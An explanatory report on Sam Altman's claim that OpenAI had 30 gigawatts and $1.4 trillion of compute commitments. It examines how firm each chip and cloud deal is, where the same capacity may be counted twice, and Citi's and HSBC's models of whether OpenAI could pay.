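# Sam Altman's claim of 30 gigawatts and $1.4 trillion in OpenAI compute commitments

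## What Altman said and what the numbers mean

OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, needs huge numbers of specialised chips to train and run its artificial intelligence models. The chips are housed in data centres, the largest of which can draw as much electricity as a city. During 2025 OpenAI announced a series of deals with chipmakers, cloud companies and builders. In late October its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deals totalled about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, at a cost of about $1.4 trillion. Press reports at the time put the company's revenue at about $13 billion a year. Investors, journalists and at least one US senator have since wanted to know whether OpenAI had bound itself to spend that much, and where the money would come from.

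Altman gave both figures on 28 October 2025, in a livestream that OpenAI (2025) held the day it announced its new corporate structure. People often date the claim to 6 November, when he published a long post on X. In the livestream, he said the company's commitments came to "a little bit over 30 gigawatts of infrastructure buildout" and called the $1.4 trillion a "total financial obligation", spread "over the next many years". He repeated the figures on X on 29 October and, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Add 1 Gigawatt of Compute Per Week*, described the $1.4 trillion as a total cost of ownership.

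The numbers were soon widely cited. In a podcast released on 31 October, the investor Brad Gerstner asked Altman how a company with a reported $13 billion of revenue could commit to $1.4 trillion. "We're doing well more revenue than that," Altman replied, as Ma (2025) reported in Fortune. On 5 November, Fortune (2025) printed both the 30-gigawatt and $1.4 trillion figures in a profile of Greg Brockman, the executive who leads the build-out.

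Altman's November post added a time frame. Bort (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI has $20B ARR and about $1.4 trillion*, quoted him as "looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next 8 years". Altman does not seem to have repeated the 30-gigawatt figure in the post. The technology site CIOL (2025) printed long extracts from it, and The Decoder's *OpenAI faces questions over calls for government support* (2025) covered its main points, but neither gives a capacity figure. The usual version of the claim, 30 gigawatts for $1.4 trillion over eight years, therefore appears to combine statements from different days.

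| Date (2025) | Where | Capacity | How Altman described the $1.4 trillion | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October | Livestream | "A little bit over" 30 GW | "Total financial obligation" | "The next many years" |
| 29 October | Post on X | About 30 GW | Total cost of ownership | None in PYMNTS's report |
| 6 November | Post on X | None in CIOL's or The Decoder's account | "Commitments" | "The next 8 years" |

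These three descriptions mean different things. A financial obligation is money that OpenAI owes to somebody. Total cost of ownership is the cost of buying or renting equipment and running it over its working life, whether or not anyone has signed for it yet. "Looking at commitments" is vaguer than either. A lender would treat the three very differently, though Altman may well have had a single calculation in mind and described it loosely. In the livestream, he named his partners, including AMD, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and SoftBank, but did not divide the total between them.

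### The "backstop" remark

Altman wrote the November post to calm a controversy over remarks by OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar. At a Wall Street Journal event on 5 November, she spoke about the difficulty of financing chips and said that OpenAI was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps government. The interviewer asked whether she meant a subsidy. According to the transcript in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm* (2025), she meant "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". Asked whether that was a federal backstop for chip investment, she said, "Exactly."

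A backstop of this kind is a government's promise to repay the lenders if the borrower can't. Lenders who hold such a promise charge less interest and lend a larger share of what the equipment is worth, which is the "loan to value" that Friar mentioned in the same answer. Suppose a company wants $10 billion of chips. If banks will lend 60% of the price, the company must raise $4 billion from its shareholders. If a guarantee persuades the banks to lend 80%, it must raise only $2 billion. At the scale of OpenAI's plans that is a very large saving, but taxpayers bear the loss if the borrower fails.

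Friar told the interviewer that nothing like that was planned, and late the same day she retracted the word "backstop." "I used the word 'backstop' and it muddied the point," she wrote in a post quoted in Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. The next day David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out any federal bailout. Within hours, according to Tom's Hardware (2025), Altman posted, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters." He added, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail."

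Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States, but he considered these different from guarantees for private data centres. He also liked the idea of governments building and owning computing capacity for their own use. Critics, including the AI commentator Gary Marcus, then pointed to a letter that OpenAI (2025) had sent to the White House on 27 October, the day before the livestream. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had used the letter to request grants, loans and loan guarantees to expand the country's industrial base, along with tax credits for AI servers and data centres. Altman replied that these proposals would help the whole industry and were not about OpenAI.

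On OpenAI's own data centres, the denial is consistent with the letter, but it is less reassuring about who would bear the risk. OpenAI would be among the biggest customers of any industry the government chose to support, and The Decoder judged that even sector-wide guarantees would move financial risk onto the public. Friar's own example also fits awkwardly with the distinction Altman drew, since data centres exist to run chips and a guarantee on the chips is hard to tell apart from a guarantee on the data centre. In January 2026 the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published a letter in which the senator asked Altman under what circumstances OpenAI would seek a taxpayer bailout to meet its commitments. OpenAI went on to argue for government-owned capacity in a letter on "strategic compute", comparing it with the country's Strategic Petroleum Reserve.

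The episode helps explain how OpenAI might finance the $1.4 trillion, which it did not have. In the livestream, Altman said he was comfortable with the total given expected revenue growth and "our ability to raise capital". In the November post, he acknowledged that the company might sell more shares or borrow more. His finance chief was thinking aloud about how to make the borrowing cheaper.

### Why build so early

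Altman also explained in the post why OpenAI would not wait for the revenue before building. He argued that large computing projects take years to build, so a company that waits for demand will be years late in meeting it. OpenAI was already limiting how much customers could use its products and holding back features and models because it was short of capacity. He concluded that the risk of having too little computing power was "more significant and more likely" than the risk of having too much.

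By Altman's account, OpenAI was short of computing power in 2025, but that is weak evidence of how much capacity customers will pay for in 2030, since a company can run short while selling much of its computing power below cost or giving it away. Altman was weighing the risk to OpenAI, but if there is too much capacity, part of the loss will fall on the suppliers and lenders who built and financed it because of OpenAI's promises. He did say that the company might be wrong, and that the market would deal with it if so.

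### Gigawatts, commitments and run rates

A watt measures the rate at which something uses energy, and a gigawatt is a billion watts. The data-centre business uses gigawatts to describe how much electricity a site can draw, and so roughly how much computing it can do. One gigawatt matches the demand of nearly a million homes (Fortune, 2025), so 30 gigawatts would match that of nearly 30 million. Gardizy (2025) put 250 gigawatts at roughly one-third of peak US power consumption, which makes 30 gigawatts about 4% of the peak.

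A gigawatt is a crude unit for computing. Newer chips do more calculation with the same electricity, so a gigawatt installed in 2030 should provide much more computing than one installed in 2025. Companies also differ in whether they count all the power a building can draw, including for cooling, or only the power that reaches the chips. Altman did not specify which he meant in the livestream.

Altman used the word "commitment" for all the capacity that OpenAI had agreed to take, so his total includes both firm contracts and looser agreements. A signed contract obliges OpenAI to pay for something on stated terms, and the supplier can sue if OpenAI breaks it. A letter of intent records that two companies plan to make a deal, but it normally doesn't oblige either of them to complete it.

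Running capacity is a separate measure that covers only chips that are installed, powered and in use. On the day of the livestream, OpenAI had very little of it compared with 30 gigawatts. Altman showed a video of the site at Abilene, Texas, the first and furthest along in OpenAI's Stargate data-centre programme, where thousands of people were still working on construction. A month earlier, Fortune had put Stargate's pipeline at "nearly 7 gigawatts", but a pipeline includes sites where construction has barely started.

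Altman wrote on 6 November that OpenAI expected to end 2025 above $20 billion in annualized revenue. Annualized revenue, or run rate, is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, commonly by multiplying one month's revenue by twelve. A $20 billion run rate in December means about $1.7 billion of sales that month. If a company grows all year, its revenue for the year will be lower than its December run rate, so a 2025 total well below $20 billion would not contradict him.

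### The arithmetic

Dividing $1.4 trillion by 30 gigawatts gives about $47 billion per gigawatt. That is in the range of other figures from the time, though on the low side. OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate as $500 billion for 10 gigawatts, or $50 billion per gigawatt, and the September pipeline of more than $400 billion for nearly 7 gigawatts works out to $57 billion or more per gigawatt. Those figures are for investment. A total cost of ownership should be higher because it also includes years of electricity and upkeep, but Altman's figure is lower. He may have expected later gigawatts to be cheaper, or left out costs that partners would carry. He may also have used the term "total cost of ownership" loosely.

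Over eight years, $1.4 trillion averages $175 billion a year. That is nearly nine times the $20 billion of annualized revenue that Altman cited, and more than thirteen times the $13 billion that reporters were using. OpenAI also has to pay for staff, research and everything else out of its revenue.

The ratio assumes even payments of $175 billion a year, which overstates the early bills and understates the late ones. Customers of this kind mostly start paying as the capacity arrives, so OpenAI would not pay $175 billion in the first year for data centres that did not yet exist. Tunguz, a venture investor who estimated the payments contract by contract, assumed that OpenAI's $300 billion deal with the cloud company Oracle would cost it $25 billion in 2027, $60 billion a year from 2028 to 2031, and $35 billion in 2032. He assumed that payments to the other suppliers would start at $2 billion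 to $4 billion and rise from there. These figures are guesses, because the contract terms are mostly private, but it is sensible to assume that payments start low and grow.

If, for example, the yearly bill started at about $39 billion and rose by that amount each year, it would reach about $311 billion in the eighth year, for a total of $1.4 trillion. OpenAI might be able to raise the first year's amount from investors, but the eighth year's would take far more revenue. Asked in the livestream what the commitments required, Altman said OpenAI would "eventually" need hundreds of billions of dollars a year in revenue. In the November post, he expected to reach that level by 2030. Construction delays would further postpone both the bills and the income the capacity was supposed to earn.

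### A gigawatt a week

In the same livestream, Altman described a much bigger ambition, separate from the commitments. He wanted an "infrastructure factory" that could add one gigawatt of capacity every week, at about $20 billion per gigawatt over the five-year life of the equipment. He said "we're not committing to this yet" and that it would be some time before OpenAI was in a financial position to start.

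At that pace OpenAI would add 52 gigawatts a year and pass its 30-gigawatt commitment in about seven months. At the hoped-for price, this would cost just over $1 trillion a year, which is where headlines such as Slashdot's *OpenAI Wants To Get To $1 Trillion a Year in Infrastructure Spend* (2025) came from. At the $47 billion per gigawatt implied by the existing commitments, it would cost about $2.4 trillion a year, so the idea depends on cutting the cost per gigawatt by more than half. Altman mentioned robots that help build data centres as one of the things it would take.

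If equipment lasts five years, chips that OpenAI installed in 2026 would reach the end of their life around 2031, within the eight years that Altman later gave. He did not say whether the $1.4 trillion included replacing them.

Altman had already set out the idea in September in a blog post, "Abundant Intelligence", in which he conceded that "the execution of this will be extremely difficult", as The Hans India's *Sam Altman Unveils Bold ‘AI Factory’ Plan to Generate a Gigawatt* reported. Inside the company he had floated a total of 250 gigawatts by 2033, according to Gardizy. He was still discussing the idea in 2026, when the podcast publisher Colossus listed "the plan to build a gigawatt of new capacity every week" among the topics of an interview with him.

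## The contracts behind the figure

By 6 November 2025, when Altman posted the eight-year version of the claim, OpenAI had made seven large deals for computing capacity, some of them part of the Stargate building programme. The two largest by capacity, with Nvidia and Broadcom, were outlines that the companies still had to turn into contracts.

| Deal (2025) | Capacity | Money | Period | What OpenAI took on | How firm |
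|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, January | 10 GW | $500 billion of planned investment | Target date of 2029 | A programme made up of other deals | Plan |
| CoreWeave, March to September | Not given | $22.4 billion | To 2029 | Renting computing | Signed contracts |
| Oracle, September | 4.5 GW | About $300 billion | Five years from 2027 | Renting computing | Signed contract |
| Nvidia, 22 September | At least 10 GW | Up to $100 billion, from Nvidia to OpenAI | From late 2026, no end date | Deploying Nvidia systems, at no stated price | Letter of intent |
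| AMD, 6 October | 6 GW | "Tens of billions" for AMD | From late 2026, no end date | Buying chips | Binding for the first 1 GW |
| Broadcom, 13 October | 10 GW | Not given | Late 2026 to end of 2029 | Deploying custom chips | Term sheet |
| Microsoft, 28 October | Not given | $250 billion | Not given | Renting computing | Signed contract |
| Amazon, 3 November | Not given | $38 billion | Seven years | Renting computing | Signed contract |

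Adding Stargate to the other rows would count some capacity twice, because the Oracle contract supplies part of Stargate's 10 gigawatts. The name had also lost its original meaning by April 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) described it as a "catchall brand" for all of OpenAI's data-centre plans.

### Cloud contracts worth $610 billion

Under a cloud contract, the supplier finds the building and the electricity, buys the chips and rents them to OpenAI. The four cloud contracts in the table total about $610 billion, nine-tenths of it with Oracle and Microsoft.

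Oracle's contract is the largest. Hamid, in *OpenAI signed a $300 billion, five-year cloud deal with Oracle*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI would buy $300 billion of computing over five years from 2027, and that the equipment would need 4.5 gigawatts. That averages $60 billion a year, or about $13 billion per gigawatt. The price looks ordinary, since Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, calculated from suppliers' disclosures that five-year contracts pay roughly $10 billion to $19 billion per gigawatt each year. So the $300 billion is probably a real price for a definite quantity of computing, which can't be said of the chip deals.

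The Oracle contract still seems to be worth about $300 billion, the amount listed in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally of signed computing contracts that the stock-market news site published in November. According to an earlier article by Cape Fear Advisors, Oracle had $664 billion of contracted revenue still to earn at the end of August, nearly ten times its sales in the last financial year. If that includes the whole OpenAI contract, one customer accounts for about 45% of the total.

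The Microsoft contract dates from the day of Altman's livestream. OpenAI (2025) announced that it had "contracted to purchase an incremental $250B of Azure services", meaning Microsoft cloud services on top of whatever it had already agreed to buy. In the same agreement, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, the first chance to supply any new capacity OpenAI wanted. The companies did not disclose how many years the $250 billion would cover or how many gigawatts it would buy.

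Microsoft and OpenAI changed other terms of their partnership in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence to OpenAI's technology would no longer be exclusive and that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud company. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap. The announcement contained nothing about the $250 billion, and AIStockWire still counted the full amount seven months later.

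OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the three months to September 2026, according to Bishop's report on Microsoft's quarterly filing, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026). *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (dasTECHNO, 2026) puts the figure for the financial year to June at $24.1 billion. Both figures include OpenAI's revenue-share payments and may include cloud services it ordered before October 2025, so they don't show how much of the $250 billion OpenAI has used.

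Amazon's original contract gave OpenAI the use of Nvidia chips in Amazon's American data centres, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *OpenAI signs $38 billion deal to power AI tools* (2025). OpenAI could start at once, and RTÉ reported that all the planned capacity was due by the end of 2026, with room to expand afterwards. In February 2026 the companies enlarged the contract, and Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, according to the website index.vn.

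AIStockWire's figures allow a rough estimate of the Amazon contract's size after its February expansion. The site listed $688 billion in OpenAI contracts with no public cancellation terms. Subtracting about $300 billion for Oracle and $250 billion for Microsoft leaves about $138 billion. If that is all Amazon's, the expansion added $100 billion to the original $38 billion.

CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, signed contracts with OpenAI worth $11.9 billion in March 2025, $4 billion in May and $6.5 billion in September.

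### Chip deals for 26 gigawatts

OpenAI's agreements with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom account for nearly all the gigawatts in Altman's claim but very little of the firmly committed spending. None of them came with a published purchase price.

The Nvidia deal is the loosest. OpenAI (2025) announced a letter of intent to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed", or about $10 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia would pay this money to OpenAI, although people often quote it as a sum OpenAI owed. Neither company has disclosed the separate, much larger sum that OpenAI would pay for the chips.

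The two companies expected to settle the details within weeks. In December they had still not signed, and Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had warned in its quarterly filing that there was "no assurance that any investment will be completed on expected terms". Early in 2026 a $30 billion equity stake replaced the plan, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). OpenAI therefore lost the prospect of up to $70 billion towards its chips, but it shed no payment obligation, because it had never agreed to a price. It remained an early customer for the new generation of Nvidia chips named in the letter of intent. Lilly (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* that Nvidia finalised a guarantee in August for one of OpenAI's planned sites.

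OpenAI's deal with AMD covered 6 gigawatts, but OpenAI was bound to buy only the first. According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the US securities regulator, OpenAI made "a binding commitment" to buy that gigawatt on signing, and the other five depended on OpenAI choosing to buy more. OpenAI (2025) called the whole deal a "definitive agreement", and AMD's finance chief expected it to bring AMD "tens of billions of dollars" in revenue.

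AMD gave OpenAI a strong reason to buy all 6 gigawatts. It issued OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages. The first batch comes with delivery of the first gigawatt, and the last requires purchases of all 6 gigawatts and an AMD share price of $600. At that price, the 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, and OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for them. Any shares it has not earned by 5 October 2030 lapse. OpenAI is not obliged to buy more than the first gigawatt.

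Broadcom is to supply chips that OpenAI designs. When OpenAI (2025) announced the plan for 10 gigawatts, the two companies already had long-standing agreements to develop and supply the chips, and a term sheet for installing them in data centres. A term sheet summarises the main points of a planned contract and is normally no more binding than a letter of intent. Installation was to begin in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029.

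### Rebuilding the total

Without a breakdown from Altman, any attempt to rebuild his two numbers is a reconstruction.

The capacity figure is easier to account for than the dollar figure. The chip deals total 26 gigawatts, and Oracle's 4.5 brings the sum to 30.5, which matches "a little bit over 30." The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts* added up the deals in the same way. It put the agreements with Nvidia, AMD, Oracle and CoreWeave at more than 20 gigawatts, consistent with 10 from Nvidia, 6 from AMD and 4.5 from Oracle. Adding Broadcom's 10 gigawatts, which that count left out, brings the total past 30.

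The cloud contracts account for $610 billion of the $1.4 trillion. The other $790 billion must come from prices assigned to the chips, at an average of about $30 billion per gigawatt over 26 gigawatts. Small changes in this price move the total by hundreds of billions of dollars.

| Assumed price per GW of chips | Cost of 26 GW | Total with the cloud contracts |
|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | $390 billion | $1.0 trillion |
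| $30 billion | About $790 billion | $1.4 trillion |
| $35 billion | $910 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| $50 billion | $1.3 trillion | $1.9 trillion |

Two of these prices come from Tunguz, who estimated a total of $1.15 trillion soon after the Amazon deal. He took the four cloud contracts at their published values. For Broadcom he assumed $35 billion per gigawatt, an industry benchmark, which gave him $350 billion. He put AMD at $90 billion, or $15 billion per gigawatt, and Nvidia at $100 billion. He warned that his estimates could be off by 30% to 50%.

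The Nvidia entry is the weak point because it uses the $100 billion Nvidia plans to invest, which works out to only $10 billion for each of the 10 gigawatts. If Nvidia's chips cost as much per gigawatt as Tunguz assumed for Broadcom's, the entry rises to $350 billion and his total to exactly $1.4 trillion. This match could easily be luck, because the calculation still prices AMD's chips at less than half as much as the others and includes the Amazon contract, which OpenAI signed six days after Altman first gave the figure.

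Altman could also have reached his total by multiplying 30 gigawatts by an estimated cost per gigawatt, rather than by adding up contracts. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's executives put the cost of a gigawatt at around $50 billion, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave the same figure in October 2026. At slightly less than that, 30 gigawatts would cost $1.4 trillion. This method fits the phrase "total cost of ownership" better. If he used it, much of the $1.4 trillion was an estimate of what the capacity would cost, regardless of who eventually signed the contracts for it.

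### One gigawatt in two deals

Adding the deals together may often count the same capacity more than once. A working gigawatt needs both a powered building and chips, and OpenAI has made some deals for buildings, some for chips and some for both.

Suppose Oracle buys a gigawatt of AMD chips for $35 billion, installs them and rents them to OpenAI for $67 billion over five years, the price its contract implies. The rent covers the cost of the chips, so OpenAI pays AMD nothing. Adding the AMD deal to the Oracle deal would count the same gigawatt twice and give a total of $102 billion, which is $35 billion more than OpenAI would pay.

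The terms allow the same capacity to be counted under more than one contract. AMD counts chips that third parties buy on OpenAI's behalf towards the 6 gigawatts, and the Broadcom systems will go partly into "partner data centers". Cloud companies also rent from one another. CoreWeave was to supply some of the computing that Google sells to OpenAI, so some of the money OpenAI pays Google can also appear in CoreWeave's accounts.

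Nobody outside the companies knows how large the overlap is. At Oracle's price, the $610 billion of cloud contracts would buy about 9 gigawatts. OpenAI had therefore arranged between 26 gigawatts, if all of that capacity runs on chips from the Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom deals, and about 35, if none of it does. Some of the capacity is probably separate, because Amazon was to start supplying Nvidia chips immediately, while the first chips under the letter of intent with Nvidia were not due until late 2026. Altman's 30 gigawatts falls within this range, so double counting alone does not make it wrong.

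Double counting affects the dollar total more. The $50 billion per gigawatt that OpenAI's executives quoted covers everything, including the building. At that price, 26 gigawatts would cost $1.3 trillion, and adding the cloud contracts would double-count any capacity that OpenAI rents.

### What outside counts include

AIStockWire's total for OpenAI in November 2026 was $730.4 billion, about half of Altman's figure. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, had put the total at $750 billion two months earlier. AIStockWire counts signed contracts at face value, or at the maximum if a contract sets only that. It lists data-centre leases separately because a company that leases a building often resells the space as cloud computing, so the same money could be counted twice.

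AIStockWire's total of $730.4 billion is lower than Tunguz's $1.15 trillion because it seems to leave out the chip deals, which make up $540 billion of his. The four cloud contracts of 2025 account for $610 billion of AIStockWire's total. The remaining $120 billion matches the likely $100 billion enlargement at Amazon plus about $20 billion for Cerebras, a chipmaker that was not among the 2025 deals, with nothing left over for AMD or Broadcom. AIStockWire's subject is contracts for computing power, so it may exclude chip orders, and their absence doesn't prove that those deals have stalled. AMD's first gigawatt, at least, was a binding order from the start.

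On this evidence, OpenAI had signed contracts for about $610 billion when Altman spoke of $1.4 trillion, or 44% of that figure. It had also signed for one gigawatt of AMD chips at an unknown price. OpenAI's later count of its capacity also suggests that "commitments" was an overstatement. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported, the company announced that it had signed contracts for 10 gigawatts in the United States, and presented this as a goal reached years early. The count covers one country and may leave out chip orders, but it is a third of the 30 gigawatts that Altman had described as commitments six months earlier.

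### Cancellation terms

How firmly a signed contract binds OpenAI depends on its exit clauses, which are mostly secret. AIStockWire found no public cancellation terms for $688 billion of the $730.4 billion, or 94%, and points out that outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI can cancel those contracts. OpenAI can cancel part of the other $42.4 billion, which is with CoreWeave and Cerebras.

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has had to disclose more about its contracts than OpenAI because it has filed to sell shares to the public. AIStockWire marks $441.7 billion of those contracts as non-cancelable. Under some, Anthropic must pay a minimum whether or not it uses the computing. Even these can be ended, for instance if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. OpenAI's contracts may well contain similar terms, but it has made no public filing, so outsiders rely on company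 announcements and its suppliers' filings.

Those suppliers don't have to disclose much about their contracts. US accounting rules require a company to disclose any customer that provides at least 10% of a single year's revenue, as Cape Fear Advisors explain. No equivalent test applies to multi-year commitments, so a contract as large as Oracle's can be largely absent from customer disclosures until the payments begin. Suppliers do report their total backlog of contracted revenue, but that figure can combine many customers. Microsoft's backlog was $677 billion in September 2026, according to its *FY27 Q1* earnings release.

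Even full disclosure of the contracts would not show whether anyone will build the capacity. A supplier has to find land, electricity, chips and lenders before it can deliver, and if it fails, OpenAI may never owe the rent. If the supplier delivers and OpenAI can't pay, a lawsuit can recover only what OpenAI has. SB Energy, a developer building data centres for OpenAI, has been unusually frank about how uncertain its income from contracts is. In September 2026 it reported a backlog of about $439 billion, of which it expected to earn about $1 billion within two years, and it told prospective shareholders that the backlog was "a hypothetical estimate based on management's assumptions".

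## Projections and models of whether OpenAI could pay

In November 2025, OpenAI's ability to pay for its contracts depended mostly on revenue it had yet to earn. In a 6 November post reported by Asianet Newsable, Altman said he expected annualized revenue to grow from $20 billion to "hundreds of billions by 2030", but conceded that "each doubling is a lot of work!"

The lowest figure that fits "hundreds of billions" is $200 billion. Reaching that from $20 billion in five years requires growth of about 58% a year, or doubling about every 18 months. On that path, the run rate would be about $32 billion at the end of 2026, $50 billion at the end of 2027, $80 billion at the end of 2028 and $126 billion at the end of 2029.

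Companies as large as OpenAI rarely grow that fast. The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws* cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that only seven US companies in fifty years had gone from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual sales within a decade. The fastest, Tesla and Meta, took seven years. When the investor Brad Gerstner suggested on his podcast that OpenAI might reach $100 billion in revenue in 2028 or 2029, Altman interrupted with "How about '27?", Ma reported. Reaching it in 2027 would mean more than doubling revenue two years in a row.

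These precedents have been a poor guide so far. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI's run rate was above $40 billion by August 2026, three times its level a year earlier and well ahead of the 58% path. You and Bye were unsure this growth would last. ChatGPT set off one burst of growth in 2023 and coding agents set off another in 2026, and each should fade as the product reaches most of the people who want it. Growth will stay high only if new abilities keep bringing in new customers.

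Altman expected the extra revenue to come from enterprise sales, consumer devices, robotics, scientific uses and an "AI cloud" that would sell computing capacity to others, CIOL reported. Some of these businesses barely existed. OpenAI had no device on sale, and in January 2026 its policy chief said only that it was "on track" to unveil one in the second half of the year, according to LexisNexis' *OpenAI CFO says annualized revenue crosses $20 billion in 2025*. The AI cloud would also compete with ChatGPT for the same data centres. Selling capacity would help most if OpenAI had built more than it needed, but other companies might then have spare capacity too, and prices would be falling.

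### The Gerstner exchange

Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital owned shares in OpenAI, was hardly a hostile questioner. He asked Altman how $13 billion of revenue could support the $1.4 trillion. *Sam Altman sometimes wishes OpenAI were public* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that Altman disputed the revenue figure and then told him, "Brad, if you want to sell your shares, I'll find you a buyer."

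Both revenue figures were defensible. OpenAI's audited accounts, which leaked in June 2026, showed revenue of $13.07 billion for 2025, according to *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026). Altman was presumably talking about the run rate, which was much higher by October.

Altman's offer to find a buyer for Gerstner's shares was a weaker answer, because OpenAI would receive no money from that sale. Eager buyers would at least suggest that the company could sell new shares, which was part of its plan for paying.

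Altman then called the plan "a forward bet" that revenue would keep growing, and accepted that it could fall short if OpenAI failed to get enough computing capacity. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who was also on the podcast, said OpenAI had beaten every business plan he had seen. Nadella had reason to praise OpenAI, since Microsoft was a major shareholder and supplier, but he had also seen plans that outsiders hadn't.

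### Revenue against the bills

Even if Altman's forecast came true, OpenAI would need a lot of outside money. If its annualized revenue climbed smoothly from $20 billion to $200 billion, it would take in about $390 billion over the five years to 2030. If the payments started at $39 billion and rose by $39 billion a year, as in the earlier illustration, the first five would total $585 billion. If annualized revenue instead reached $300 billion by the end of 2030, OpenAI would take in about $520 billion, which is still less than the payments.

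Revenue also has to cover staff, research, marketing, administration and Microsoft's share of sales. According to the leaked accounts, OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, including $19.2 billion on research and development and $5.7 billion on sales and marketing. The direct cost of providing its products, much of it probably computing, was another $7.5 billion, TechSpot reported.

Microsoft received $17.2 billion of the total. The remaining $16.8 billion, some of which went to other computing suppliers, was more than OpenAI's revenue, so OpenAI would have lost money in 2025 even if everything it bought from Microsoft had been free.

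### Citi's estimate

In October 2025, Citi analyst Chris Danely estimated that OpenAI's chip deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom would require $1.3 trillion of capital spending by 2030. He assumed that each of the 26 gigawatts promised in those deals would cost $50 billion for chips, energy infrastructure and construction. *OpenAI would have to spend over $1 trillion*, Nenni's repost of a Yahoo Finance story, reports the estimate.

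Citi expected OpenAI's revenue to reach $163 billion in 2030. That is one year of revenue, while the $1.3 trillion is five years of spending. If revenue grew smoothly from $13 billion to Citi's figure, it would total about $380 billion over the five years, about $900 billion less than the spending, before counting any other costs.

The research firm Bernstein put the price of a gigawatt of data center capacity at about $35 billion, while Nvidia had given $50 billion to $60 billion, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein thought Nvidia's figure was probably based on later, more expensive generations of chips. At $35 billion per gigawatt, Citi's total would fall to $910 billion.

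Timing could matter even more. The Nvidia and AMD deals, which made up 16 of the 26 gigawatts, had no end date, so nothing in the announcements required OpenAI to finish by 2030. If only half the capacity were ready by then, the bill would be $650 billion. Citi also priced the capacity as though OpenAI would pay for construction up front. When a supplier builds a data centre and rents it to OpenAI, OpenAI pays over several years but pays more in total, because the rent has to cover the supplier's interest and profit.

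### HSBC's funding gap

HSBC's model, published in November 2025, more closely matched how OpenAI buys most of its computing. HSBC's analysts estimated that the company's cloud and infrastructure costs would total $792 billion from late 2025 to 2030, and $1.4 trillion by 2033. They projected revenue of about $213 billion in 2030, which left OpenAI $207 billion short (Lichtenberg, 2025, *OpenAI won't make money by 2030*).

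HSBC took Altman's $1.4 trillion as given, so its model tests whether OpenAI could pay that sum and is not independent evidence that OpenAI owed it. HSBC noted that OpenAI was aiming for 36 gigawatts by the end of the decade, but the bank's cost projections imply slower delivery. About $608 billion of the projected cost falls in the three years after 2030, or roughly $200 billion a year. At the Oracle contract's price of about $13 billion per gigawatt a year, that would rent only 15 gigawatts. HSBC may have assumed lower prices, but it is very unlikely to have expected OpenAI to pay for all 36.

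HSBC's revenue forecast was generous. It assumed that OpenAI would have three billion users by 2030 and that 10% of them would pay, twice the share at the time. OpenAI's internal forecast was reportedly 2.6 billion users with 8.5% paying, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Just $200 Billion Away From Still Losing Money, HSBC Says*. HSBC's forecast therefore implied about 300 million subscribers, against 221 million in OpenAI's. HSBC also assumed that companies selling chatbots would take about 2% of the digital advertising market.

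HSBC calculated that raising the share of users who pay from 10% to 20% would add $194 billion of revenue, almost enough to close the gap. That figure is probably a total over several years, because 300 million extra subscribers at $20 a month would bring in only $72 billion a year.

The table applies simple arithmetic to the two banks' published figures. Only the $194 billion behind the 20% row is HSBC's own calculation.

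| Starting result | Changed assumption | New result |
|---|---|---|
| Citi: $1.3 trillion of spending by 2030 | $35 billion per GW | $910 billion |
| Citi | $60 billion per GW | $1.56 trillion |
| Citi | Half the capacity ready by 2030 | $650 billion |
| HSBC: $207 billion gap | 20% of users pay | About $13 billion |
| HSBC | OpenAI's own forecast of paying users | About $260 billion |
| HSBC | Infrastructure costs 10% lower | About $130 billion |
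| HSBC | A quarter of infrastructure costs slip past 2030 | About $10 billion, before any lost revenue |

HSBC's estimate of the funding gap varies so widely because the gap is the difference between two much larger sums. PYMNTS's *HSBC Says OpenAI Could Need $207 Billion of New Financing* quotes the analysts as saying they didn't know how far OpenAI could adjust its commitments to match demand or its finances. OpenAI might need little new money if it could cancel or delay a quarter of the capacity, but it could need far more than $207 billion if it couldn't change the contracts and subscriptions fell short of expectations.

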